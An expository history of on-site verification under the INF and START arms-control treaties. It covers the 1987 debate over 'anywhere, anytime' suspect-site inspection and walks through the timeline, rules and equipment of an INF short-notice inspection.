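# Short-notice and suspect-site inspections under the INF and START treaties

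## The two treaties and the purpose of inspection

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987 and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991. The INF Treaty abolished one class of missile, and START capped both countries' long-range nuclear forces. Under both treaties, American and Soviet officers visited each other's missile bases, depots and factories to check that the other side was complying. Many of these visits were short-notice inspections, in which the team named the site only after landing and the host then had a matter of hours to get it there. START added the suspect-site inspection, a short-notice visit to one of a few listed factories and similar facilities where workers could have secretly assembled mobile missiles.

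Neither treaty let inspectors go wherever they liked. Unless the host agreed to something more, they could enter only places on an agreed list.

### What the treaties banned and limited

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and gave the two countries three years to destroy their existing ones, along with the launchers and support equipment. The ban covered every such missile within this range, whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional. Harahan singles out this choice as important in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

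The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001, after thirteen years. From then on, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*, each country could check the other only by national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. The ban remained in force for another eighteen years, until the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. In *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty*, Esper (2019) announced the withdrawal and gave repeated Russian violations as the reason.

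Gorbachev and George Bush signed START in Moscow on 31 July 1991. The Soviet Union broke up that December and left strategic nuclear weapons in four new states, so START entered into force only on 5 December 1994, with Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan as parties alongside the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* (2022), each side could keep up to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, with up to 6,000 warheads attributed to them, of which no more than 1,100 could be on mobile land-based missiles. START and its inspection rights expired on 5 December 2009.

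The INF Treaty banned the missiles it covered, so once the eliminations were over, finding even one anywhere was enough to establish a violation. START capped the number of missiles but did not ban them, so an inspector who found one had to compare it with a total to tell whether the treaty had been violated.

### Why satellites were not enough

Satellites can find and count missile silos, which stay in one place, but both treaties had to deal with missiles that moved. The Soviet SS-20, the main target of the INF Treaty, carried three nuclear warheads and was launched from the twelve-wheeled truck that transported it. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, which prints the treaty text with a short history, describes the SS-20 as easy to conceal and quick to redeploy. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union also began to field mobile intercontinental missiles,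 the SS-25 on trucks and the SS-24 on trains.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that estimates of Soviet missile production were uncertain because satellites could not watch a factory at all times, and analysts could not reliably tell which of the many vehicles coming and going carried missiles. During the START talks, the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union already had. U.S. officials feared a hidden stock that the Soviet Union could use to reload launchers during a war or to add quickly to its deployed force.

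Satellite cameras could not see through roofs, and both treaties contain a provision that addresses this limit. Under the INF Treaty, either side could ask the other to open the roofs of the launcher shelters at a base for longer-range mobile missiles and bring the missiles into the open. The host had six hours to comply and had to leave everything on view until twelve hours after the request, so that a satellite could pass over. START's suspect-site inspections arose from the worry that a hall where technicians join the stages of a missile can look, from above, like any other large industrial building.

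Inspectors at a listed base could learn nothing directly about a missile hidden in a barn two hundred kilometres away. Their visits were useful because the INF Treaty also restricted where missiles could be. Until their destruction, missiles and launchers had to be in the listed areas, bases and support facilities, or in transit between them. A missile anywhere else, for any reason, was a violation, and one good photograph would be evidence of it. At the listed places, the number of missiles had to match the number the host had reported. Anyone who wanted to keep extra missiles therefore had to store and maintain them in secret, away from every listed site.

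That costs money, and it weakens the owner's own confidence that the hidden weapons will work. The Congressional Research Service treats imposing these burdens as a large part of the purpose of verification. It also concedes that START's rules for mobile missiles would not have stopped a determined Soviet effort to build and hide some extra ones. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that under the INF Treaty he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not field a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without the United States getting some indication of it. By that standard, inspections could serve their purpose even if they missed a few hidden missiles.

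### The machinery both treaties shared

Inspections started from a data exchange in which each side listed its missiles, launchers and facilities. A listed facility that was open to inspection is called a declared site. The INF list, for example, records nine missiles and nine launchers at the SS-20 base at Postavy, in what is now Belarus, and gives the base's coordinates to the second of arc. The two governments updated the data every six months. They also had to report each movement of an INF missile or launcher no later than 48 hours after it ended. The inspectors' basic task was to compare these entries with what they found on site. The Congressional Research Service states that START inspections were meant to confirm information from satellites and data exchanges, not to serve as an independent source.

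Governments exchanged the names of their inspectors in advance. The INF Treaty allowed a pool of up to 200 inspectors, and START allowed 400. According to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, published online by the Federation of American Scientists, the inspected country could reject a proposed START inspector only if that person was under indictment on its territory, had a criminal conviction, or had been expelled before. It could reject people proposed for permanent posts at factory gates for any reason. These monitors would stay longer and move about more freely, so they worried the counter-intelligence services more.

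An inspection team had to arrive at a point of entry, an airport named in the treaty, and the host's deadline for taking the team to the site started there. The INF Treaty named eleven of these airports. Americans inspecting sites on Soviet territory landed at Moscow or, for the eastern sites, initially at Irkutsk and later at Ulan-Ude. Officials of the inspected side, called in-country escorts, met the team and stayed with it until it left. Each visit followed a fixed sequence of notices, travel, inspection and signed report.

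Both treaties set annual quotas for short-notice inspections. The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. Inspectors could visit both active and closed bases and depots. START allowed each side 15 inspections a year to check updated data or visit suspect sites, 10 to count the warheads on individual missiles, and three at formerly declared facilities.

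Reciprocity, the rule that each party has the same inspection rights and duties, gave the two countries equal quotas but unequal coverage, because the Soviet Union had more sites. With twenty visits a year, the United States could inspect about 15 per cent of the roughly 130 Soviet sites, while the Soviet Union could inspect about 65 per cent of the 31 American ones.

Each treaty created a standing joint commission to handle disputes, the Special Verification Commission for INF and the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission for START. Either side could call a meeting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the full text of START, requires its commission to resolve questions of compliance and agree on improvements. Neither treaty names an arbiter, so if the two governments disagreed about what an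 inspector had a right to see, they had to settle it themselves or leave it unresolved.

Short-notice inspections were one of five kinds under the INF Treaty. The other four were:

- **Baseline inspections**, in the first months of the treaty, when each side could check the other's declared bases and support facilities against the initial data.
- **Elimination inspections**, in which inspectors watched the host destroy missiles and launchers at designated places, eight of them Soviet and four American.
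- **Closeout inspections**, within 60 days of a site's scheduled closure, to confirm that missile activity there had stopped.
- **Portal monitoring**, the permanent stationing of up to 30 foreign monitors at a factory's gate. The Americans went to Votkinsk in the Urals, where workers had assembled SS-20s, and the Soviets to Magna in Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. They could patrol the perimeter but not go inside.

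START kept all of these and expanded the list to twelve types of inspection, plus monitoring at factory gates. Several of the additions were exhibitions, at which the host displayed a missile or bomber so the other side could measure it and recognise the type later.

### The sites and the new agency

Harahan counts 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones under the INF Treaty. The State Department counts 133 and 31, and Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, counts 133 and 34. Some of the sites were in allied countries, since the Soviet Union kept missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the United States had bases in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. None of these allies was a party to the treaty, and Soviet officers needed Italy's consent to enter a base in Sicily. The United States therefore signed a separate agreement with its five host countries in December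 1987. The treaty also barred each side from conducting more than half of its yearly short-notice inspections in any one allied country.

No American organisation existed to do this work. On 15 January 1988 Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create one, and on 26 January the department founded the On-Site Inspection Agency. Its first director was Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, a Russian speaker who had been army attaché in Moscow. About forty people reported for duty in Washington in February. Early estimates were that the agency would eventually need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. The planners had considered housing it in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but they chose the Defense Department because the other agency had only 188 employees and the heads of the armed services were uneasy about Soviet inspectors on their bases.

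One division of the new agency inspected Soviet sites and another escorted Soviet teams around American ones. Both worked for Lajoie, and an interpretation of the rules that helped the inspectors could later cause problems for the escorts.

The first American team inspected the SS-20 base at Rechitsa on 1 July 1988, and fifty Soviet inspectors landed at an air base in California the same day. When inspections ended thirteen years later, Ambassador Steven Steiner said in Moscow that the United States had made 540 INF inspections and the other side 311, according to the International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). A State Department fact sheet issued five days earlier gave 851 for the United States and 540 for the other side. Since 540 and 311 add up to 851, the fact sheet probably listed the total as the American share.

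### On-site inspection before 1987

American negotiators had been asking the Soviet Union for on-site inspection for more than thirty years. They got it in places where neither country kept weapons. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed inspection of research stations, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allowed it on the moon. Inspection on the two countries' own territory was harder to agree on. The test ban treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal partly because the two governments could not agree on how many inspections a ban on them would need. The arms agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's.

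The first real change came at Stockholm in September 1986, when the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states signed an agreement on military exercises in Europe. It created what diplomats called challenge inspections, in which a state could send four officers to observe a large exercise in another country and the host had no right to refuse. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister at the time, later said that European governments had crossed a historical threshold by accepting this principle. In practice, the right was limited. A state could use it against members of the opposing alliance only once a year, and in 1987 the signatories carried out five inspections in total, one of them American.

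Missile bases are secret and permanent, unlike military exercises, which the host announces weeks ahead and holds in open country. The INF Treaty opened more than 150 missile bases and other missile facilities to inspection. For part of 1987, American negotiators also wanted the right to inspect any place in the Soviet Union, but they withdrew the demand before the signing.

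## The 1987 American demand to inspect anywhere, and its withdrawal

On 4 March 1987 American negotiators in Geneva presented a draft INF treaty without detailed inspection rules. The draft was less ambitious than the treaty signed that December, since it let each country keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles outside Europe, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones on American soil. The inspection rules took another week because European governments, above all West Germany's, objected to Soviet inspectors on their territory.

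The United States proposed the rules on 12 March. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's staff history of the talks, which Staples (1988) sent to other departments in *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*, lists them. Most resemble the terms the two countries eventually signed: data exchanges, observed destruction, and short-notice inspections of declared sites. The list also included short-notice inspection of "suspect sites", which in these talks meant any place where one side thought the other might be keeping missiles covered by the treaty. This proposal became known as "anywhere, anytime" inspection.

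An administration official told reporters that day that inspectors would go "on demand" and the host could not refuse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*. In principle, no site would be exempt. If the Soviet Union asked to see CIA headquarters, the United States would ask to see KGB headquarters. The official expected both sides to avoid such requests, since the Soviet Union had more secrets to lose.

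Few American officials thought Moscow would accept the whole package. Time reported in September 1987 that some hard-liners in Washington saw that as an advantage, because a demand the Soviets had to reject would prevent a treaty.

### The Soviet answer

Gorbachev had already accepted on-site inspection in principle when he met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986. On 14 April 1987 he told George Shultz, the American secretary of state, that he would accept a stricter system than the United States was prepared for, according to a summary of the Soviet record by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

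The draft treaty that Soviet negotiators presented on 27 April was less forthcoming. According to Staples's overview, it adopted most of the American inspection measures but left out suspect-site inspections and the initial inspections to check each side's declared numbers. In a few places it went further than the American text, by including inspections of test ranges, American bases in third countries and private factories.

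By June the two sides "differed radically" on suspect sites, and each had proposed terms that favored it. The American text covered sites where the missiles might be, but only those that one of the two governments owned or operated, and only within a yearly quota. This would have opened practically every Soviet factory, because the state owned industry, but left many private American plants closed. The Soviets asked for access to American military bases in all third countries, and to any site, whoever owned it, in the parts of Western Europe where American missiles stood. The United States had many more foreign bases than the Soviet Union did.

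The treaty itself then changed. On 22 July, Gorbachev told an Indonesian newspaper that he would give up both intermediate-range missiles (1,000 to 5,500 kilometres) and shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 kilometres) worldwide. His negotiators confirmed this in Geneva the next day. This "double global zero" removed the 100 warheads that each side was going to keep. One of the Soviet conditions was that the verification procedures be modified.

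Two weeks later, on 6 August, Shevardnadze told the disarmament conference in Geneva that the Soviet Union would accept mandatory inspection of any location under a chemical weapons ban, with no right of refusal and regardless of who owned the site. Until then, Moscow had wanted a right to refuse such inspections in exceptional cases. American officials noticed the change, although the offer did not cover missiles.

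A secret State Department briefing paper (1987) for Shevardnadze's visit to Washington that September reported that Soviet negotiators in the missile talks were not rejecting suspect-site inspection but insisting on the right to inspect any American military base or manufacturing plant in the world, public or private. The department thought they wanted to persuade Western publics that Moscow was serious about verification and to make Washington be the one to refuse.

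### The retreat in August

Reagan approved a new position over the weekend of 22 and 23 August, and officials described it to reporters on the Monday. It would almost eliminate the right to visit the site of a suspected violation. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, sets out the terms. Short-notice inspections would continue for five to ten years after the missiles were gone, but only at a few declared facilities chosen in advance, none of them in Europe. The United States also dropped its demand to keep monitors permanently at missile plants.

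Most of the objections came from the American side. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*, the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency (which intercepts foreign communications) and the Department of Energy (which builds nuclear warheads) wanted to prohibit such inspections wherever a visitor might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany did not want Soviet officers inspecting suspected missile sites near their own sensitive bases.

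The Pentagon worried about Soviet inspectors entering its contractors' plants. One official told Time that the thought of Soviet officers walking around a Martin-Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". Senator Dale Bumpers had said in March that Congress would need to pass a law before Soviet inspectors could enter private plants, though Pentagon officials doubted it. Others asked whether such inspections would breach the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches.

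All these objections could have been made in March, and some were. Frank Carlucci, then Reagan's national security adviser, said in 1987 that the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American plants was dividing the intelligence agencies and troubling some allies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*. The objections became urgent once it seemed the Soviets might agree. "Nobody thought seriously about what the impact on us would be," said Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington.

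Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the main reason for the change was opposition from the intelligence agencies and the allies, and that the worldwide ban was secondary. Staples's overview first explains that the United States proposed suspect-site inspection for a treaty under which both sides would keep some missiles, and reconsidered once they agreed to keep none. It then describes the same calculation that the agencies had been pressing. Since any right would be reciprocal, the government weighed Soviet access to sensitive sites and private property in the United States against what American inspectors might learn in the Soviet Union. It concluded that inspections short of "anywhere, anytime" served American interests better.

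The terms of the August proposal suggest that the reporters had the order right. The allies' wishes explain why the remaining inspections would all be outside Europe. A worldwide ban is a reason to think that fewer inspections are needed, but it does not explain their location, since a former missile base in West Germany is as easy to check as one in Arizona.

By December officials were saying this openly. In a Washington speech a week after the signing, reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze said that only inspection at any time and place, with no possibility of refusal, could offer hope of guaranteeing that no missile was hidden. He added that giving Soviet inspectors that right in the United States was not in the American interest. A senior official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Cheating on Arms Treaty Not Worth It,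 Experts Say* said Americans could not go anywhere in the Soviet Union because "we don't want the Soviets to go anytime, anywhere, anyplace in the United States".

### Whether a total ban made the search unnecessary

Conservatives who had trusted Reagan on verification were angry. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation said the new arrangements did not guarantee that the Soviets would not cheat. Senator Orrin Hatch, usually an ally of the White House, predicted a "hue and cry for stronger verification measures".

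Dewey's paper, published four days after the announcement, makes the case at greater length. An SS-20 was 56 feet long and would fit in a tunnel or a moderately sized building. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had acknowledged in 1986 that they could not locate 36 SS-20 launchers. A factory for such missiles need not be large and could look like an ordinary one. Dewey concludes that inspecting the known plants would prove little and that the United States needed prompt access to any facility it suspected, but admits that even this might not be enough.

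The administration replied that a total ban had made these inspections unnecessary. The White House said that with every missile gone, there would be no factories or working launch sites left to inspect, and that a secret force would be harder to maintain.

Part of this reply held for less than two months. In October, Soviet negotiators disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20 looked much like that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20 and would go on assembling the SS-25, so there was a factory to monitor after all. The permanent monitors that the United States had given up in August returned to the treaty, this time at the Soviets' suggestion.

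The rest of the argument is better, but it conflates two possible effects of a ban. One, as Dewey grants, is that a violation becomes easier to prove, because nobody has to argue about whether a missile is one of the 33 SS-20s that the earlier plan allowed. This is true at a declared base but matters much less for an SS-20 found in a barn, which would have been a violation under either version because the American draft of March already prohibited missiles outside the listed areas.

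The total ban did make cheating harder to hide. As long as each side kept some missiles, it had to be free to build and test them and to train crews. According to Staples's overview, nobody could propose a ban on production or flight tests until the remaining 100 warheads were gone. A side hiding missiles could have drawn on this lawful activity for spare parts, trained crews and test results. Under a total ban, any flight test of an SS-20 was itself a conspicuous violation. On this basis, Nitze argued in his December speech that the Soviets might hide some missiles but could not test them, train troops to use them or keep up the necessary bases without being detected.

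Michael Krepon, a verification specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had high confidence that the United States would detect missile tests but low confidence that the declared number of missiles was right. American intelligence agencies disagreed about the number. The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s. According to a February 1988 newspaper report in the CIA file, the CIA had estimated between 550 and 600 and then raised its figure to 700, while the Defense Intelligence Agency kept its estimate at between 1,000 and 1,200. If the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate was right, the Soviet list omitted several hundred missiles, and American inspectors had no right to look for them at undeclared sites.

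It is doubtful that suspect-site inspections would have found many of them. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a January 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, points out that the grounds for any challenge would have to come from satellites, eavesdropping and other intelligence. With a yearly quota and no leads, inspectors could have searched Soviet warehouses for decades and found nothing. The right would have been valuable when a satellite photograph or an informant pointed to a particular building and inspectors needed to see what was inside. It would also have made any hiding place less safe, because the Soviets could never be sure that the Americans had no such lead.

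The administration was right that a ban made hidden missiles less useful, but the treaty gave inspectors no means of finding them, as its critics said. How much this mattered depends on how useful a few dozen untested missiles would have been to the Soviet Union, which already had thousands of warheads on longer-range missiles that could reach the same targets.

The administration still wanted suspect-site inspections in START. Nitze said in the same speech that the treaty would need them because it would not ban missiles outright, and that the Soviets had accepted them "at least in principle" at the December summit. Carlucci, by then secretary of defense, told senators that a START treaty would have to let Americans visit any suspect missile site they wished. The treaty signed in 1991 instead gave them access to a short list of facilities.

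### What the negotiators kept

The final INF Treaty was stricter than the American position of August, because short-notice inspections covered the declared bases and depots generally, including those in Europe, rather than just a handful. To secure the allies' agreement, the United States held back its draft of the inspection rules until it had consulted the five host governments. It presented the draft on 14 September.

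Two of the rules in that draft were hard to negotiate. One was the short notice. The United States wanted only a few hours between the naming of a site and the team's arrival, so that the host would have no time to remove anything. Soviet negotiators at first rejected the whole idea. They mainly wanted enough time to arrange transport and prepare the site. The Americans said that inspections without surprise would be neither effective nor credible. At the ministers' meeting in Moscow in October, the United States offered to let the host fly the visiting team in its own aircraft, provided the Soviets accepted the rest of the American procedures. The Soviets later gave way on short notice.

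The other dispute was about the purpose of inspections. The Soviet negotiators assumed that inspectors would count the missiles and launchers their hosts showed them, which could only confirm the hosts' own figures. The Americans wanted inspectors to check that a base held no more than the declared number, so they asked for the right to enter any structure and open any container on the site that could hide a missile, a missile stage or a launcher. The Soviets eventually agreed to this as well.

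The two rules depend on each other. With three days' notice, the host can remove anything a thorough search would find, and arriving within hours gains inspectors little if they may not open the sheds. Together the rules made it risky to keep undeclared missiles at a declared site. They also limited what the United States had to expose. In his January 1988 message to the Senate, published by the Federation of American Scientists as *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, Reagan said that the short-notice inspections were designed to verify Soviet compliance while protecting sensitive intelligence and defence facilities.

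### Whether Moscow would have accepted

The National Security Archive holds that the Soviets accepted the "any time and place" proposal, to the Americans' surprise, and were willing to go beyond it. Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, saw the new Soviet position on verification as a symbol of growing trust. Gorbachev's offer to Shultz in April and Shevardnadze's speech in August support this view. Soviet conduct also provides some evidence for it. Between 28 and 30 August, days after the American retreat, American officers inspected a Soviet military exercise near Minsk under the Stockholm agreement, and the State Department recorded that the Soviets had complied fully.

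The negotiating record, however, makes it hard to believe that the Soviet government was ready to open every building in the country to thorough searches at short notice. Its April draft of the INF treaty left out suspect sites, and so, according to the State Department's September paper, did its START draft. In the autumn its negotiators were still resisting short notice and proper searches even at bases whose coordinates they were about to hand over. When the United States backed down, the Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov welcomed the change and said that diplomats could now solve the remaining problems. In *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, a history by former American officials, Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012) remember the United States as almost always the side asking for more verification and the Soviets as often resisting, though they call the extent of Moscow's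 shift unprecedented.

Soviet documents do not settle whether Gorbachev meant his offer to Shultz. The Archive's summaries of three Politburo meetings, in February, April and July 1987, describe decisions to negotiate on these missiles separately from other weapons and to give up both classes worldwide. They mention no decision to let Americans inspect any site they chose. Gorbachev may have meant the offer without having put it to his generals. He may also have seen little risk in it, since he demanded access to every American base and factory in return, and Washington was unlikely to agree.

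Dewey had urged the administration to call what he took to be a Soviet bluff. He very much doubted that a country that kept 98 per cent of its land closed to foreigners would ever allow such inspections. The administration could find out only by keeping the March proposal and accepting the Soviet counter-demand, but the American agencies whose sites would have been open to Soviet inspectors were unwilling to take that risk.

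## An INF short-notice inspection from notification to signed report

The Protocol on Inspections, which is part of the INF Treaty, sets a limit in hours for almost every step of a short-notice inspection, from the first message that a team is coming to the signing of the team's report.

Suppose an American team wants to inspect the SS-20 base at Postavy. It lands in Moscow at 10:00 on a Tuesday, and its leader names the base as early as the rules allow. The limits below come from the State Department's published text of the protocol.

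| Step | Limit | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a team is coming | At least 16 hours before the estimated arrival | By 18:00 Monday |
| Naming of the site | 4 to 24 hours after the estimated arrival | 14:00 Tuesday |
| Start of the ban on moving missiles off the site | Within 1 hour of the time set for naming | By 15:00 Tuesday |
| Arrival at the site | Within 9 hours of the time set for naming | By 23:00 Tuesday |
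| End of the briefing and safety instructions | Within 1 hour of arrival at the site | By midnight Tuesday |
| End of the inspection | Within 24 hours, plus up to 8 if the escort agrees | By midnight Wednesday |
| Draft report to the escort | Within 2 hours of the end of the inspection | By 02:00 Thursday |
| Signed report | Within 4 hours of the end of the inspection | By 04:00 Thursday |

The two sides would sign the report no later than 38 hours after the Soviet escort learned the name of the base, or 46 hours if the escort had agreed to the longest extension.

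### What the host knew in advance

The first message went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices the two governments agreed in 1987 to create for such exchanges. It gave the airport, the estimated time of arrival, the names of the inspectors and aircrew, and when the team leader would name the site. The host had one hour to acknowledge it.

Only the choice of site was therefore a surprise to the host. At least 20 hours before the deadline for naming the site, it always knew that a team was coming. The protocol did not bar the host from moving missiles off a base during that time, so a commander with undeclared missiles could have driven them away.

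A Soviet commander hiding missiles could not have known whether an American team was coming to his base. Harahan, the official historian of the On-Site Inspection Agency, counts 72 bases and support facilities in the western Soviet Union that American teams reached through Moscow. To be safe, every commander hiding missiles would have had to move them each time a team announced itself, up to 20 times a year, and a satellite might have photographed them on the road.

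The host could narrow down the site from the airport, since a team had to land at the point of entry closest to it. A team landing at Ulan-Ude was going to an eastern base. In allied countries with only one INF site, the host knew the exact destination. According to Richter's tables, the United States had one site in Italy and one in the Netherlands, and the Soviet Union had one in Czechoslovakia. A Soviet team that announced a landing in Rome could only be going to the cruise missile base at Comiso in Sicily, and the Americans there had more than a day to prepare.

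The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) records that the parties added points of entry at Minsk, Kiev and Almaty after the Soviet Union broke up. Inspectors could then reach sites in the new countries, but a team that landed in Almaty could only go on to a site in Kazakhstan.

### Nine hours to the gate

Escorts met the aircraft and examined the team's equipment in front of the inspectors to make sure none of it could be used for purposes unrelated to the treaty. They could impound anything that failed until the team went home. The inspectors had the legal immunities of diplomats. The host country provided their food, beds, transport and medical care, but the inspecting country paid for its aircraft's fuel.

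By the time set in the first message, the team leader told the escort the type of inspection and the site's name and coordinates. The host then had an hour to impose the pre-inspection restrictions. Until the team arrived, no missile, missile stage, launcher or support equipment covered by the treaty could leave the site. No inspectors were at the site yet, so for up to nine hours the inspecting side could check compliance only by satellite.

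Harahan writes that neither government could have met the nine-hour deadline without keeping aircraft ready for the purpose. Soviet teams that landed at Dulles airport outside Washington could choose among five sites in the eastern half of the United States, and only the one in Maryland was close. The others were in Oklahoma, Alabama, Florida and Texas, and each required a flight and a bus ride. The U.S. Air Force agreed in the spring of 1988 to give these trips priority and to hold backup aircraft in case one broke down.

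Diplomatic clearance for a special American flight into the Soviet Union usually took up to 30 days. For INF flights, the two governments agreed on standing clearances and fixed air routes. They also waived, for most of these flights, the usual requirement that a pilot or navigator from the host country fly along.

If the host missed the nine-hour deadline, the inspectors could carry out the inspection anyway or cancel it. A cancelled inspection did not count against their quota, so the host could not use up the other side's inspections by stalling.

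### Twenty-four hours at the site

An inspection team had at most ten members, including a leader and a deputy, and at least two had to speak the host's language. People who worked at the site joined the escort. Throughout the inspection, the inspectors could telephone their embassy on a line the host provided.

The briefing and safety instructions took up the first hour. At an active base, the escort had to tell the team leader how many missiles, stages, launchers, support structures and pieces of support equipment were present, and hand over a diagram showing where they were. The inspectors then had specific numbers and locations to check. At Postavy, the escort would have reported nine missiles and nine launchers, unless Soviet units had already begun to remove them.

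The inspectors could check the whole site, up to the boundary drawn in the treaty's data exchange. A team of ten could split into as many as five groups, each with at least two people. Some could patrol the perimeter or stand at the exits, and no vehicle large enough to carry a missile could leave until they had looked inside. Before searching a large building, the team could also post people at any door wide enough for a missile, to stop the host from moving one out while inspectors came in by another door.

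Inspectors could look inside any structure, container or vehicle, and under any cover, if the space was large enough to hold one of the host's own banned missiles, stages, launchers or pieces of support equipment. If it was too small, they could only measure it from outside to confirm that. The American cruise missile came in a canister just under seven metres long and 54 centimetres across, so a Soviet inspector at an American base could ask about fairly small containers.

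Different rules applied to the missiles themselves:

- **A missile, stage or launcher:** the inspectors could look at it from outside and measure it.
- **A container that the host said held a banned missile:** they could measure it to confirm that there was no room for a second one.
- **A container that the host said held no missile, although one would fit:** they could weigh it or look inside.
- **A launch canister for a missile that the treaty permitted:** they could examine only the outside, with tape measures and radiation detectors, apart from a special arrangement for the SS-25.

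At a closed base the host had more control and took the measurements itself, at the inspectors' request. If a large object was covered, the host had to satisfy the team that it was not a banned missile or launcher, but it could do this by lifting part of the cover, weighing the object or in some other way. By then the army might be using the base for something else, and these rules let it protect the new activity.

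Harahan calls the equipment a "low" technology approach. Each American inspector carried two tape measures, a plumb bob (a weight on a cord, for finding the vertical), a tape for measuring the diameter of cylinders, a flashlight, a compass and a roll of seals that would show tampering. Each Soviet inspector had three tape measures (20, 10 and 5 metres), a flashlight, a compass and a sealing device. Both teams brought four heavy-duty scales, two Polaroid cameras and a radiation detector, and they had to carry everything to the site by hand.

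Inspectors could do most of their work with a tape measure, because the treaty's data gave the length, diameter and weight of every missile type. In the summer of 1988, a team under Commander John C. Williams of the U.S. Navy measured all six Soviet missile systems and corrected the declared figures where necessary. Later American teams compared their measurements with his team's. Simple tools also suited the hosts, who could easily see what a tape measure could record.

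Both sides seem to have grown used to the routine. After an inspection of the SS-20 base at Kansk in Siberia in March 1989, the American team and its Soviet escorts posed for a group photograph in front of a large map of the host unit's "Battle Path".

### When the escort could not explain something

The treaty's term for an open question was "ambiguity", which the negotiators never formally defined. Harahan explains that in practice an inspector could raise one over any aspect of the treaty. For example, a building might not match its description in the treaty documents, or soldiers at a destruction site might have cut up a launcher in a way that did not seem to follow the agreed procedure.

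The inspector first asked the escort, who had to provide the clarification needed to remove the doubt while the team was still there. If the doubt concerned an object or building and the answer did not settle it, the team could ask for a photograph. The team supplied the camera, and a member of the escort took two pictures, one for each side.

The host controlled what was in the frame, so an inspector could not photograph a radar or a guard post on the way to a missile shed. Polaroids develop on the spot, so both teams saw the same picture before anyone left, and neither could later produce a different one.

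If the question was still open when the inspection ended, the team leader wrote it into the report and attached the photograph and any explanation from the escort. Officials in the two capitals then decided whether it mattered. If they thought it did, they could take it to the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's joint commission in Geneva; otherwise it stayed in the report as a note.

The procedure kept a dispute between a few officers from becoming a confrontation at a missile base. Its weakness was that the inspectors still had to leave on time. They could not keep a questionable building sealed while diplomats discussed it, and its contents might be gone by the time they finished. In that case the American government would have had a photograph and an explanation, and could have gone back for another look only by using another inspection from its quota.

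The team leader wrote a short, factual report in English and Russian. It listed the type of inspection, the site, the number of treaty items the team had seen and any measurements, which one person from each side had already signed to certify. The host could add comments. The team leader and a member of the escort then signed the report, and each side kept a copy.

By signing the report, the two officers agreed only on what had been at the base that day. As Richter points out, inspectors and escorts had no authority to judge whether the host was obeying the treaty; that was a matter for their governments. This made the report easier to sign, since an escort could confirm that a shed held ten missiles without admitting that there should have been nine.

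After signing the report, the team had to go straight back to the point of entry and leave the country within 24 hours. In the first months of the treaty, inspectors checking the initial data could go directly from one base to another, but a short-notice team could not. Each short-notice visit needed its own flight and advance notice. Each side could also inspect only one active site and one closed site at a time under this quota, so it could not surprise several active bases at once.

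### Equal quotas and unequal coverage

Sixty of each side's 185 short-notice visits fell in the first three years, when the quota was highest. The treaty refers to calendar years, but the parties counted each year from June to May.

Some sites in the data exchange were exempt from these visits, mainly the plants that had produced the missiles. Foreign monitors at the gates of Votkinsk and Magna partly made up for this, although they could check only what came out. Plants that had made launchers were not exempt. Soviet inspectors checked one of them, the Martin Marietta plant at Middle River, Maryland, in August 1988, despite the Pentagon's earlier worries about such visits.

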